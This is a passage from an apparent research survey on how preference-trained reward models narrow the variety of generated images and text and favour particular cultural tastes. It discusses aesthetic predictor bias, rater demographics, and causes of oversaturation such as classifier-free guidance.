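The other quality scores for Flow-GRPO moved in different directions. The average score from a separate aesthetic predictor fell from 6.42 to 5.89, and the CLIP score for how well images match their prompts also fell. But ImageReward's average rose slightly, so an auditor who used only ImageReward as the independent check would have found nothing wrong. Reward models trained on similar choices may share a bias, so GenEval is a better check here.

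SRPO kept or increased variety on three of the four measures, but its HPSv2.1 score ended lower than it started, so it is not an example of raising that score without losing variety.

People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of images and chose which of five generators best produced the requested variety. They chose Flow-GRPO's images 7.7% of the time for tone and 8.6% for style, compared with 26.7% and 18.2% for untuned FLUX. D2-Align, the researchers' own method, won in every category. The researchers were not neutral, since they had designed both the benchmark and one of the competing methods. They also took Flow-GRPO's settings from a configuration for PickScore, and a KL penalty chosen for HPSv2.1 might have preserved more variety. These problems cast more doubt on the ranking of the methods than on the finding that variety fell.

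Adding CLIP to the reward helped Flow-GRPO considerably. Its style coverage ended at 0.133 instead of 0.044, its GenEval accuracy stayed close to the original, and its faces were as varied as before tuning. However, its HPSv2.1 score rose by only 0.033 instead of 0.057, so some of the benefit may have come from optimizing less strongly for HPSv2.1.

With CLIP, DanceGRPO's HPSv2.1 score rose less than half as much as without it, yet its style coverage was slightly lower, so weaker optimisation doesn't explain everything. CLIP may itself favour some styles. Comparing saved copies of the generators at the same HPSv2.1 score would show how much changing the reward contributes.

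### Character names in fiction

In text, some traits are easy to count without embeddings. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* examined 44,782 stories by 20 language models in four languages. It measures the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name i belongs to c_i of the N characters, this chance is

Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

If three of ten characters are called Elara and the other seven all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 6/90, or 6.7%. The models averaged 7.3% on this measure when they chose names freely, and a typical model gave its most common name to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most frequent names in all four languages. In the French stories, 16.6% of characters were called Leo, compared with 0.7% of French births.

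When the researchers banned each model's 20 favourite names, the models developed new favourites. The old favourites' contribution to the chance of a match fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but other names now contributed 1.4%. One model called 44 characters Hemlock. A test that searched only for the old names would have missed the new favourites. The ban also made the names less realistic, since the share of German characters with a name found in a civil register fell from 43% to 9%.

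Verbalized sampling worked better. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names, then proposed five sets of names with probabilities. Choosing among the sets by those probabilities cut the chance of a match to 0.8%, and rejecting overused names cut it to 0.4%.

The measure covers only names, so it misses similarities between stories that share a plot but use different names for their characters. The study also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it shows how concentrated the names are but not whether that training increased the concentration.

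### Similar answers from different models

The best-known evidence that different language models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 100 open-ended requests from real chats to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a self-help page.

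Answers to different requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so an average similarity of 0.71 between two models' answers is not evidence that the answers express the same ideas.

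Some of the effect remains, since between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8. In one test by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, even though the sampling method was meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to identify what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers they collected and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from the original study. However, time was one of the least varied of their 12 topics, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

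### When variety disappears during training

Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion parameters, through three versions of its training to find out which stage reduces variety. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the average difference in meaning between pairs of answers. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

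| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, which skips the first two stages | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety when it was trained to imitate answers written by only two other models, which left little for preference optimisation to remove. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and was then trained on answers from more varied sources, which restored some of the lost variety. Preference optimisation had a larger effect on Instruct than on Think, but that effect isn't necessarily due to human taste, because a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs.

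Two studies of the earlier OLMo-2 family also found losses of diversity at more than one training stage. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) measured how hard an answer is for a base model to predict, given the other answers, and corrected for incoherence. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this measure fell at every stage.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point in a text. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote stories, supervised fine-tuning reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and preference optimisation reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, preference optimisation reduced it more (25.6%) than fine-tuning did (14.9%). Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that stories became more predictable mainly during fine-tuning may therefore not hold for larger models.

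### Losing only the bad outputs

A developer could object that much of the lost variety was worthless. Base models produce some incoherent stories and some hands with seven fingers, and removing these makes the outputs more alike. If only these failures disappear, the fall in diversity is an improvement.

To check whether training reduces diversity only by removing mistakes, an auditor can compare diversity among outputs of equal quality. If it does, correct answers should stay as varied as before. Karouzos and colleagues tested this on tasks with checkable answers, measuring the average distance among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained when they counted only correct answers. On short programming problems, 38% remained. Removing mistakes therefore explains most of the loss on the programming problems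 but little of it on the instruction test.

Stories and pictures have no correct answer to check. A language model judge preferred the fully trained Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Among 16 stories, the effective number of different ones fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The stories probably improved, but these figures don't show how many of the lost kinds of story were worth keeping.

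An auditor could have people rate outputs from the base and tuned models without telling them which is which. For each prompt, the auditor would then compare the diversity of equal numbers of similarly rated outputs from each model. The base model may have to generate many more outputs to supply enough good ones. The auditor should also keep individual ratings, since averages hide disagreement among raters.

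The reward model shouldn't rate the outputs. If it gives low scores to grainy photographs, the test will count them all as bad outputs and won't record their disappearance as a loss. The model may also give a higher score to one of two answers that people like equally. Jiang and colleagues found that reward models' scores agreed less well with average human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. Part of that drop is statistical, since correlations usually fall when the ratings cover a narrower range.

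The objection is least convincing for the FLUX results. The DivGenBench prompts explicitly specified the styles and tones that disappeared, and GenEval accuracy fell along with variety. Tuning with HPSv2.1 alone therefore did more than remove failed pictures.

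## Finding whose culture the scores favour

When tuning narrows a generator's range of styles, the styles that remain may come from some cultures more than others. An auditor can check a reward model for this by using it to score pictures already labelled by culture and style, then finding out who supplied the ratings it learned from. Taylor and colleagues did both for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which is easy to test on museum collections because it ignores the prompt, so the pictures don't need captions.

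### Scoring a museum's collection

Taylor and colleagues scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, the threshold for the most selective LAION dataset, and all were by Western or Japanese artists. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

None of the high-scoring images came from the museum's Islamic or Egyptian departments, or from its department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Together these three departments have 32,514 images in the collection, so at the museum's average rate about 23 would have scored high.

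| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6 or more | Scored 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 4.70 | 1 | 0 |
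| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

The medians matter more than the top scores for a developer who uses the predictor as a filter. At a threshold of 5, which the makers of Stable Diffusion v1 used, most of the European paintings would pass, but more than half of the images in every other department in the table would fail.

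### Western art or flat pictures

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor judges art by Western tastes. But the table also fits a simpler explanation, that the predictor favours flat pictures over photographs of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts have almost the same median score as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median, although it is familiar to Western taste. Islamic art reached a score of 6 more than three times as often as European sculpture and decorative arts. Taylor and colleagues accept that a preference for two-dimensional, figurative art may be part of the explanation.

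Their second collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 works, mainly by Western artists from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, portraits and landscapes make up 39% of the collection but 73% of the works that scored at least 6.5. Two French painters of city scenes, Édouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, account for 376 of these high scorers. Without those 376 works, the three genres would still make up about 68% of the high scorers, so the two painters explain only part of the preference.

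Style also mattered. About 6% of realist works scored at least 6.5, compared with 0.5% of Cubist ones. Only one of 762 works by Picasso reached that score, and none of 479 by Dalí did. A preference for Western art can't explain why Picasso scores so much lower than Cortès. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism, but that doesn't fit the Japanese prints, with their outlines and flat areas of colour.

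A preference for realistic pictures can disadvantage some cultures even if the predictor responds to style rather than culture. Realism was one of the main standards for judging Western painting for centuries, and a filter that favours it will remove more work from traditions with other aims.

Something besides flatness may also affect the scores. The museum's Asian collection includes Chinese landscape paintings as well as Japanese prints, yet no Chinese artist appears among the top scorers. This could be another effect of style, since many Chinese landscapes are in ink with little colour. An auditor could compare painted landscapes from China, Persia and Europe, matched for colour, condition and how the museum photographed them. If the European ones still scored higher, neither flatness nor subject would explain the difference.

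### Captions that don't fit a simple Western bias

Taylor and colleagues also examined the captions of about 1.2 billion images that had scored at least 4.5. Among images scoring 6.5 or more, captions mentioned women more often than expected by chance, and mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people less often.

The results for religion and ethnicity are harder to interpret. Words for Hindus, Buddhists and Christians were over-represented, and words for Jews and Muslims were under-represented. Images were more likely to score highly if their captions mentioned Asian or African communities than if they mentioned European, Caucasian or Latin American ones. A simple preference for Western subjects would produce the opposite result.

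Taylor and colleagues point out that people often don't mention whiteness in a caption, so the word "Caucasian" may pick out an unusual set of pictures. "African" could also describe an elephant or a sunset, and a nature photography agency was among the 25 most common sources of high-scoring images. The captions are therefore weak evidence of how the predictor scores people of different ethnicities. They also don't contradict the finding that optimising for some other reward models turned Black subjects White, since that experiment changed the people in the pictures directly.

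The counts are also very uneven. Among the high scorers, 15,706 captions mentioned women, but only 26 contained a word for Latin Americans and none contained "non-binary". The dataset contains only images with English captions, so it left out many pictures from places where English isn't the main language before the predictor scored anything.

### Who supplied the ratings

The predictor's training data came from three groups of raters, whom Taylor and colleagues traced through papers, code repositories and an unlisted YouTube video.

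- About 60% of the images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members rated them between 2002 and 2012. Less than a third of the world's population used the internet during that period.
- About 34% were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts through a bot on the chat service Discord. The 50 most active members gave 87.4% of the ratings.
- The remaining 6% were images with logos, rated by 18 volunteers.

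Most images in the second and third groups had only one rater, so averaging can't cancel out that person's taste, although a predictor trained on many such images will still smooth out some of it. The documentation for the Discord data includes a warning that its raters were largely Western, educated and fond of fantasy and "nerdy" subjects, which the organisers assumed without surveying anyone. For the contest site, Taylor and colleagues inferred from the site's language and the period that the raters were Western.

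The scores fit the raters' backgrounds, but that doesn't show that the raters' culture caused the scores. A model trained mostly on photographs might give low scores to Cubism and carved masks no matter who rated the photographs. To test this, researchers could ask people in several countries to rate the same training images, train a predictor on each country's ratings, and use each predictor to score the museum collection. If every predictor scored European paintings highest, the choice of training images would be a more likely cause than the raters' culture.

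Newer reward models have much larger datasets but not necessarily a wider range of raters. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) lists only 57 annotators for the 798,000 comparisons behind HPSv2, an average of 14,000 each. Guo and colleagues report that 88.95% of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40.

Age may affect the scores too. Maerten and colleagues trained a model to predict the taste of particular people and groups, then used it to choose prompts for an image generator. The resulting images for younger people were consistently more saturated. They argue that reward models apply the taste of their dominant raters as if it were a general standard. That is plausible for saturation, but the evidence is a model's predictions about age groups and a few example images. Comparing younger and older people's ratings of the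 same images would test the claim more directly.

### Symmetry in Britain and Egypt

An unrepresentative group of raters matters only if other people's tastes differ. For abstract symmetry, they seem to differ little, at least between Britain and Egypt. Makin, Helmy and Bertamini (2017), in *Visual cortex activation predicts visual preference*, asked 50 people in each country to rate dot patterns from 0 to 100. They compared the ratings with a measure of how obvious a pattern's regularity is:

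W = E / N

N is the number of dots, and E counts the evidence for regularity. A pattern of 40 dots with one mirror axis has 20 matching pairs, so E is 20 and W is 20/40, or 0.5. If the same 40 dots formed two identical blocks side by side, E would be the number of blocks minus 1, so W would be 1/40, or 0.025. Most people notice the mirror symmetry much faster than the repetition.

Across 16 types of pattern, the average preference for a regular pattern over a random one correlated with W at 0.90. Averaging makes the relationship look stronger than it is for individuals, where measures of this kind explained between a third and a half of the variation. The Egyptian participants responded more strongly to additional mirror axes than the British participants did. But they were also younger on average, and 47 of the 50 were women or girls, compared with 30 in Britain, so the stronger response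 may not be cultural.

In a larger study, *A cross-cultural comparison for preference for symmetry*, Bode, Helmy and Bertamini (2017) tested 200 students in each country with six classes of symmetry. Their results supported earlier findings of agreement about mirror and rotational symmetry, but the Egyptian students preferred simple patterns more strongly.

People in Britain and Egypt may have acquired the same preference for symmetry from similar experiences rather than being born with it. *The aesthetic preference for symmetry dissociates from early-emerging attention to symmetry* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2018) found that four-year-olds looked longer at symmetrical patterns but didn't say they liked them more. If the preference is acquired, results from two groups of mostly university students may not apply to people who grew up with very different objects and images.

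### Colour in Britain and Namibia

Colour preferences differ much more. Psychologists had long claimed that people everywhere like blue and dislike yellowish colours, but nearly all the evidence came from industrialised countries. *Color Preferences Are Not Universal* (Taylor, Clifford and Franklin, 2013) compared 42 British students with 38 Himba adults, members of a semi-nomadic people in northern Namibia. Most Himba villages have few manufactured objects. Participants rated 24 colours on a screen, and those who didn't use numbers showed how much they liked each colour with up to ten white sticks.

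The two groups' preferences had little in common. The Himba showed none of the supposedly universal patterns, including the reported difference between men and women. This suggests that people in the countries that gave similar answers to Komar and Melamid's polls may have agreed because they had seen many of the same products and advertisements.

One theory holds that people like the colours of things they like, such as clear skies and clean water. The appeal of associated objects accounted for 80% of the variation in colour preferences in an American study, but only 44% in a Japanese sample. Among the Himba, the relationship between associated objects and preference differed strikingly from the British one. The theory may describe part of how colour preferences form, but it can't replace asking people in each place what they like.

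These results are for plain patches of colour, so they don't predict how Himba viewers would rate a photograph. Someone who dislikes a blue rectangle may still prefer a blue sky to a green one.

### Where one pooled score will misjudge people

The effect of pooling depends on how many raters come from each group. Suppose 90% of raters come from country A, where 70% of people prefer the warmer of two pictures, and 10% come from country B, where 30% do. The warmer picture wins 66% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. If a base model produces both pictures equally often, tuning with a β of 0.1 makes the warmer one appear more than 99% of the time. People in country B then rarely get the cooler picture, which most of them prefer.

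With equal numbers of raters from the two countries, the preferences would cancel out. That would be better for country B, but neither group would get more of what it prefers.

Based on the experimental evidence, a pooled score should work reasonably well for simple symmetrical designs. If most of its raters are British, it may favour more complexity than Egyptian users like. Colour is the most likely source of serious errors, especially for people whose surroundings differ from those of the raters. Strong optimisation could also amplify colour preferences, since some reward models already give higher scores to more colourful pictures.

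Landscapes are harder to predict. The agreement about landscape photographs in Vessel's study doesn't show that Chinese and Western viewers would rank a Chinese ink landscape and a European oil painting the same way, and neither does the dislike of mirrored scenery that Bertamini and colleagues found. An auditor should have both groups rate paintings from both traditions, including unfamiliar works so that viewers aren't just choosing ones they recognise. If each group preferred its own tradition, a score learned mainly from one group would misjudge the other group's preferences. If both preferred the same paintings, the predictor's low scores for Chinese art would be wrong for both groups.

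A person's background may nevertheless be a weak predictor of what that person likes. When Maerten and colleagues removed demographic information from their model, the rank correlation between its predictions and new users' ratings fell only from 0.498 to 0.490. Average tastes can differ between two countries even when most of the variation is between people in the same country. The test combined age, gender and other details across three datasets, so it doesn't isolate the effect of nationality, and it can't detect differences between countries that supplied few raters.

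### Indian and American writers

For text, the best direct evidence of a cultural shift comes from people writing with AI suggestions. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Each wrote in English about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking for leave. About half of them received short suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed.

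The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. To find out which group's writing had changed more, the researchers compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. Suggestions moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Indian writing plausibly changed more, but the significance tests overstate the certainty because they treated thousands of pairs as independent when each text appeared in many pairs.

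A classifier identified the writer's country with 90.6% accuracy when people wrote unaided and 83.5% when they wrote with suggestions. For the leave emails, which had few obvious cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

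GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. People writing about Diwali unaided often described acts of worship, while those with suggestions wrote more generally about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The evidence that suggestions changed which food or festival people chose is weaker. Three Indian texts written with AI named sushi as a favourite food and none written without it did, while the share choosing Christmas hardly changed (13.9% against 12.5%).

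AI also supplied more of the Indian participants' text, about 53% compared with 42% for Americans, which could explain some of the larger shift. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier reliance as part of the cultural effect rather than something to remove from the analysis. That is reasonable for judging what happens when people use the tool, but it makes the experiment less informative about how Western the suggestions were.

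The study doesn't show that preference training caused the shift. All the suggestions came from one finished model, and a base model trained largely on American text might also have suggested pizza and Christmas. A fairer test would give different groups of writers suggestions from a base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and then after preference training. If Indian writing moved further towards American writing only with the last one, raters' preferences would be a likely cause. The raters' countries would still matter, because preference training with Indian raters might move the writing the other way.

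### Datasets that record who the raters are

Several datasets published in 2026 make it easier to investigate raters' backgrounds, but they record different things.

| Dataset or study | What it collected | What it records or reports about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Maerten and colleagues | About 70,000 ratings of 5,077 AI images, 15 people per image | Age, gender and nationality |
| *XPASS-Vis* (2026) | Ratings of art, fashion and landscapes | Almost all from East Asia |
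| *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) | More than 250,000 votes on chatbot answers | No personal background; 89% of the data is in French |
| *Jury Duty* (2026) | Ratings for a study of AI judges and cultural ambiguity | Ten people chosen for their cultural affiliation, aged 24 to 30 |

The French government runs compar:IA, and its data could help researchers train models on French speakers' preferences. But the language of a vote doesn't reliably show the voter's country, since a vote in French may come from Paris, Dakar or Montreal. The voters also aren't a representative sample of French speakers, because the service doesn't require accounts and schools and universities use it widely.

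Researchers can also train a reward model specifically on cultural expectations. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (2026) describes one trained on pairs of images that differ in details such as clothing, utensils and gestures. The researchers removed about 9% of the pairs because people scored the two images too similarly, leaving 3,323. Like HPSv3's agreement filter, this step may discard cases where people from the same culture disagree.

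The ratings that Maerten and colleagues collected are the most useful for auditing existing image reward models, because they include each rater's nationality and multiple people's scores for the same images. On their test set, HPSv3 correctly predicted which of two images a person preferred 64.3% of the time, while the LAION predictor was correct 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance. Researchers could calculate these figures separately for each nationality, using only images that people from several countries had rated. With about 200 raters in total, many countries would have too few for a reliable estimate, but researchers could still detect a large gap between the best-represented countries.

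## Separating human taste from other causes

A generator can produce glossy or conventional pictures even if nobody prefers them. The network underneath the reward model, the training method, the generator's settings and its original training data can all have that effect. Before blaming human taste for a trait, an auditor needs four findings:

1. Raters prefer the trait when the items they compare differ in nothing else.
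2. The reward model favours the trait more than its starting network does.
3. Optimising for the reward increases the trait, and does so more than optimising for a neutral target like the one Abdel Magid and colleagues used.
4. Taking the preference out of the reward, with everything else unchanged, stops the increase.

If raters show no preference for a trait that the reward model scores highly, the reward model is probably wrong. If CLIP already scores the trait highly, the preference may come from captioned pictures on the internet, although those also reflect what people choose to photograph and share.

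Removing the human preference is the most direct way to test whether it causes a bias, but also the hardest. Cai and colleagues' experiment with gender came close to doing this. The rebalanced data suggested for testing the preference for familiar prose would also work for traits such as curved contours.

### How the main candidates score

A blank in the table isn't a negative result, and it doesn't mean that no one has run the test.

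| Trait | Raters prefer it | Reward model favours it more than its starting network | Optimisation increases it | Removing the preference stops the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive faces | Yes, though raters judged attractiveness after ranking | Yes, for models built on CLIP | Yes, in several generators | Correction works on scores; effect on a generator unknown |
| Polish | Unclear; people like extra contrast only in brief viewing | Yes, in most models tested | Yes, with PickScore and HPSv2.1 | Suggestive, but the altered reward also asked for realism |
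| Cheerful mood | | Yes, for ImageReward compared with BLIP | Yes, in one generator | |
| Typical prose | Mild preference, with quality only partly matched | No clear increase in trained judges | Stories became more predictable mainly before preference training | |
| Symmetry | Yes for abstract shapes, weakly for faces, reversed for landscapes | | | |
| Curved contours | Yes, on average (g = 0.39) | | | |

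The evidence is strongest for attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues also adjusted reward scores to remove their dependence on a face's estimated attractiveness. Across 9,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score fell from 0.33 to 0.09. This shows that the preference can be removed from the scores of existing images, but not that a generator tuned on the corrected scores would stop making faces prettier.

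There is good evidence that people prefer symmetry and curvature, but the table has no evidence that reward models do, so it is only a prediction that generators will favor rounded objects. For cheerful mood, the table has evidence from reward models, but good evidence from people is missing. A generator's tendency to produce smiling faces is therefore not yet evidence that raters prefer them.

### Penalties for detail

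A reward model can be wrong about what people like. Ba, Zhang and colleagues, in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that models based on CLIP and BLIP give low scores to richly detailed pictures because of how these networks compare pictures with text. They approximate CLIP's score as

I(v;t) / √(I(t) × I(v))

Here I(t) is the information in the prompt, I(v) is the information in the picture, and I(v;t) is the information they share. Suppose a prompt contains 4 units of information and a picture contains those 4 plus 5 more. The score is 4/√(4 × 9), or 0.67. If a second picture contains the same 4 units plus 12 more, its score is 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. Both pictures include everything in the prompt, but the second scores lower because it has more extra detail. The formula is only a rough model of CLIP, which compares embeddings and doesn't calculate information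 directly.

An appendix to *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) reports a test in which a language model added style and detail to 800 short prompts, and six generators made pictures from both versions. For every generator, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and an HPS model all gave lower average scores to the pictures from the longer prompts. The LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt, gave them higher scores.

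These lower scores are errors only if people like the detailed pictures more, and the evidence for that is indirect. In the main dataset, the researchers labelled the detailed pictures as preferred based on how they had made the pictures, not on raters' choices. In a separate user study, ten annotators preferred a generator tuned on the researchers' new picture-only score to the untuned version in 71% of comparisons, but the tuned generator may have improved in ways other than detail.

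The penalty is also small in some preference models. PickScore's average fell by between 0.02 and 0.29, depending on the generator. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, drops of that size would reduce an even chance of winning to between 49.5% and about 43%. In a separate test, Ba and colleagues found that PickScore scored the detailed picture above an ordinary preferred one 75% of the time, compared with 72% for HPSv2 and 53% for CLIP. The detailed pictures came from a newer generator, so their general quality may have helped. Still, preference training seems to have offset much of CLIP's penalty. So if a tuned generator produces sparse pictures, an auditor should suspect the starting network before the raters.

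Optimising for a score can ruin a generator even when no preference data are involved. When Ba and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP alone, training collapsed and the model's GenEval accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.13.

### Colour casts

Different reward models also push generators towards different colours. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that HPSv2 favours reddish tones, PickScore purple images, and ImageReward overexposed areas. A taste shared by people in general can't explain all three preferences.

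The colour casts could still reflect differences between the groups of raters, though it would be odd if the users of one web app especially liked purple. Yuan and colleagues found almost no difference in colour quality between the pictures those users chose and the ones they rejected. Shen and colleagues mention that developers have used CLIP's tendency towards underexposure to balance HPSv2.1's oversaturation. CLIP was not trained on human ratings, so a network can evidently acquire an exposure bias without them.

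The reports of colour casts don't include figures, so the size of the casts is unknown. An auditor could compare the average hue of chosen and rejected pictures in each dataset. If PickScore's raters didn't choose purple pictures more often than chance, the purple cast would be the model's error.

Agreement between reward models doesn't prove that they reflect human taste. A generator tuned on HPSv2's choices also scored well on other public reward models, but Yuan and colleagues suspect that these models share biases.

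### Training methods that exaggerate a score

The same reward can give different results depending on how a developer optimises for it. Shen and colleagues tuned FLUX Dev on PickScore using only the early, noisiest steps of image generation, only the late steps, or all of them. For 200 prompts, annotators compared the three pictures and marked the worst one if it was too saturated, too smooth or short of detail. Training on only the late steps produced significantly more of these faults. All three versions used the same reward, so PickScore alone can't explain the difference. The late steps mainly determine texture and colour, so training on them may be an easy way to raise the score without improving the picture.

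Another problem comes from methods that compare several images from the same prompt. They typically subtract the group's average score from each image's score and divide by the group's standard deviation. Two images that score 0.280 and 0.282 therefore get −1 and +1, the same as two images that score 0.20 and 0.40, although the second gap is 100 times larger. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this makes generators optimize for tiny, meaningless differences, because HPSv2.1 and CLIP often give nearly equal scores to images from one prompt.

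The argument rests on theory and a few examples, but it affects how an auditor should interpret strong amplification. The tiny difference that was amplified might be random error, or it might be a real human preference too weak to matter to anyone. In the second case, the direction of the bias came from raters, but most of its strength came from the training method.

### Saturation from guidance

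Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the generator predicts the finished picture once with the prompt (C) and once without it (U). It then combines the predictions as

U + w(C − U)

The guidance scale w is usually above 1, which exaggerates the prompt's effect. High values also produce garish colours, even without a reward model.

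Sadat, Hilliges and Weber (2024), in *Eliminating Oversaturation and Artifacts of High Guidance Scales in Diffusion Models*, explain why. They split the difference C − U into a part that points in the same direction as C and a part at right angles to it. Adding more of the part that points the same way just multiplies C by

1 + (w − 1)k

where k is the length of that part relative to C. If k is 0.05, a guidance scale of 5 multiplies the prediction by 1.2 and a scale of 15 multiplies it by 1.7. This pushes colours towards their extremes, much like turning up the contrast on a screen. In their example images, this part mainly added saturation, while the part at right angles improved quality.

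Sadat and colleagues then reduced the part of each guidance adjustment that acts like a contrast control and limited the adjustment's size. Average saturation, on a scale from 0 (grey) to 1 (fully saturated), fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for SDXL with a guidance scale of 15, and from 0.46 to 0.33 for EDM2-S. EDM2-S draws ImageNet categories and takes no written prompt, so a rater's preference for vivid answers to prompts can't explain its result.

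Song and Lai (2025), in *Rethinking Oversaturation in Classifier-Free Guidance via Low Frequency*, measured the effect at several guidance scales:

| Generator | Scale 5 | Scale 10 | Scale 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| SDXL | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Another explanation for oversaturation is that small adjustments accumulate in parts of the picture that change little from step to step. Both explanations may be right. The studies report quite different saturation values for SDXL at a scale of 15 (0.28 and 0.39), so an auditor shouldn't compare figures from different set-ups.

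A related method, autoguidance, exaggerates the difference between a generator and a weaker version of it. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) found that autoguidance also oversaturates pictures at scales above about 2. Oversaturation therefore isn't specific to following a prompt.

People's taste may still play an indirect part, because developers use high guidance scales to make pictures look better overall. *Guidance Matters* (2026) found that scores from the reward model HPSv2 kept rising over a wide range of guidance scales, even after quality had started to fall, and that HPSv3 has a similar weakness. A developer who chose the guidance scale by HPSv2's score would probably set it too high. Tuning on HPSv2 might also teach a generator to imitate the look of strong guidance, which would make it hard to tell from a finished picture whether guidance or tuning had caused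 that look.

### Stock scenes without preference training

Outputs can also become more conventional without a reward. Hintze and colleagues (2025) studied loops in which one model captions a picture and another draws a new picture from the caption. The pictures converged on stock scenes, although the loop included no preference training.

A likely reason is that captions leave out unusual details and generators fill the gaps with common ones, which would happen even if no one preferred the common ones. If an unusual detail has a 90% chance of surviving each round of captioning and generation, it has about a 12% chance of surviving 20 rounds.

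The loop doesn't completely rule out human taste as a cause, because a developer may have used an aesthetic predictor to filter the generator's original training data. It also exaggerates what happens in ordinary use, where most people generate a picture from a prompt only once. But an auditor can use it to compare a base model with its preference-tuned version. If both converge on the same scenes at the same speed, preference training probably isn't what makes those scenes common.

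### Choices made at a glance

Even a real preference among raters may depend on how the pictures are presented. In a side-by-side comparison, a brighter or more colourful picture stands out. Shen and colleagues cite an agreement rate of only 59.7% for HPSv2's data, so raters must often have found the choice close, and brightness or colour could have decided it.

Some evidence suggests that these biases are stronger when people judge quickly. In laboratory studies, preferences for curves and contrast are stronger when viewing time is short. In Mannering and colleagues' study, participants who took longer over the survey tended to favour attractive faces less, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant. ImageReward's attractiveness bias may be weaker partly because its annotators took more time, writing a description of each picture before ranking.

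Researchers could separate these influences by randomly assigning raters to see the same pictures for 2 or 20 seconds, in pairs or one at a time. If raters favoured vivid colour only in quick paired comparisons, that would be a human response but a poor guide to which picture someone would want on a wall. A reward model trained on those choices would mislead the developer even if it had learned them correctly.

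### Diagnosing glossy, oversaturated pictures

Suppose a developer tunes an image generator on HPSv2.1, and users complain that its pictures are glossy and too colourful. An auditor should measure gloss and saturation separately because they may have different causes. Software can calculate saturation, but people will probably have to judge gloss.

The auditor starts with the guidance scale, which is cheap to change. The base and tuned models generate pictures from the same prompts and starting noise, at two guidance scales. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

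| Generator | Saturation at scale 5 | Saturation at scale 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.34 |
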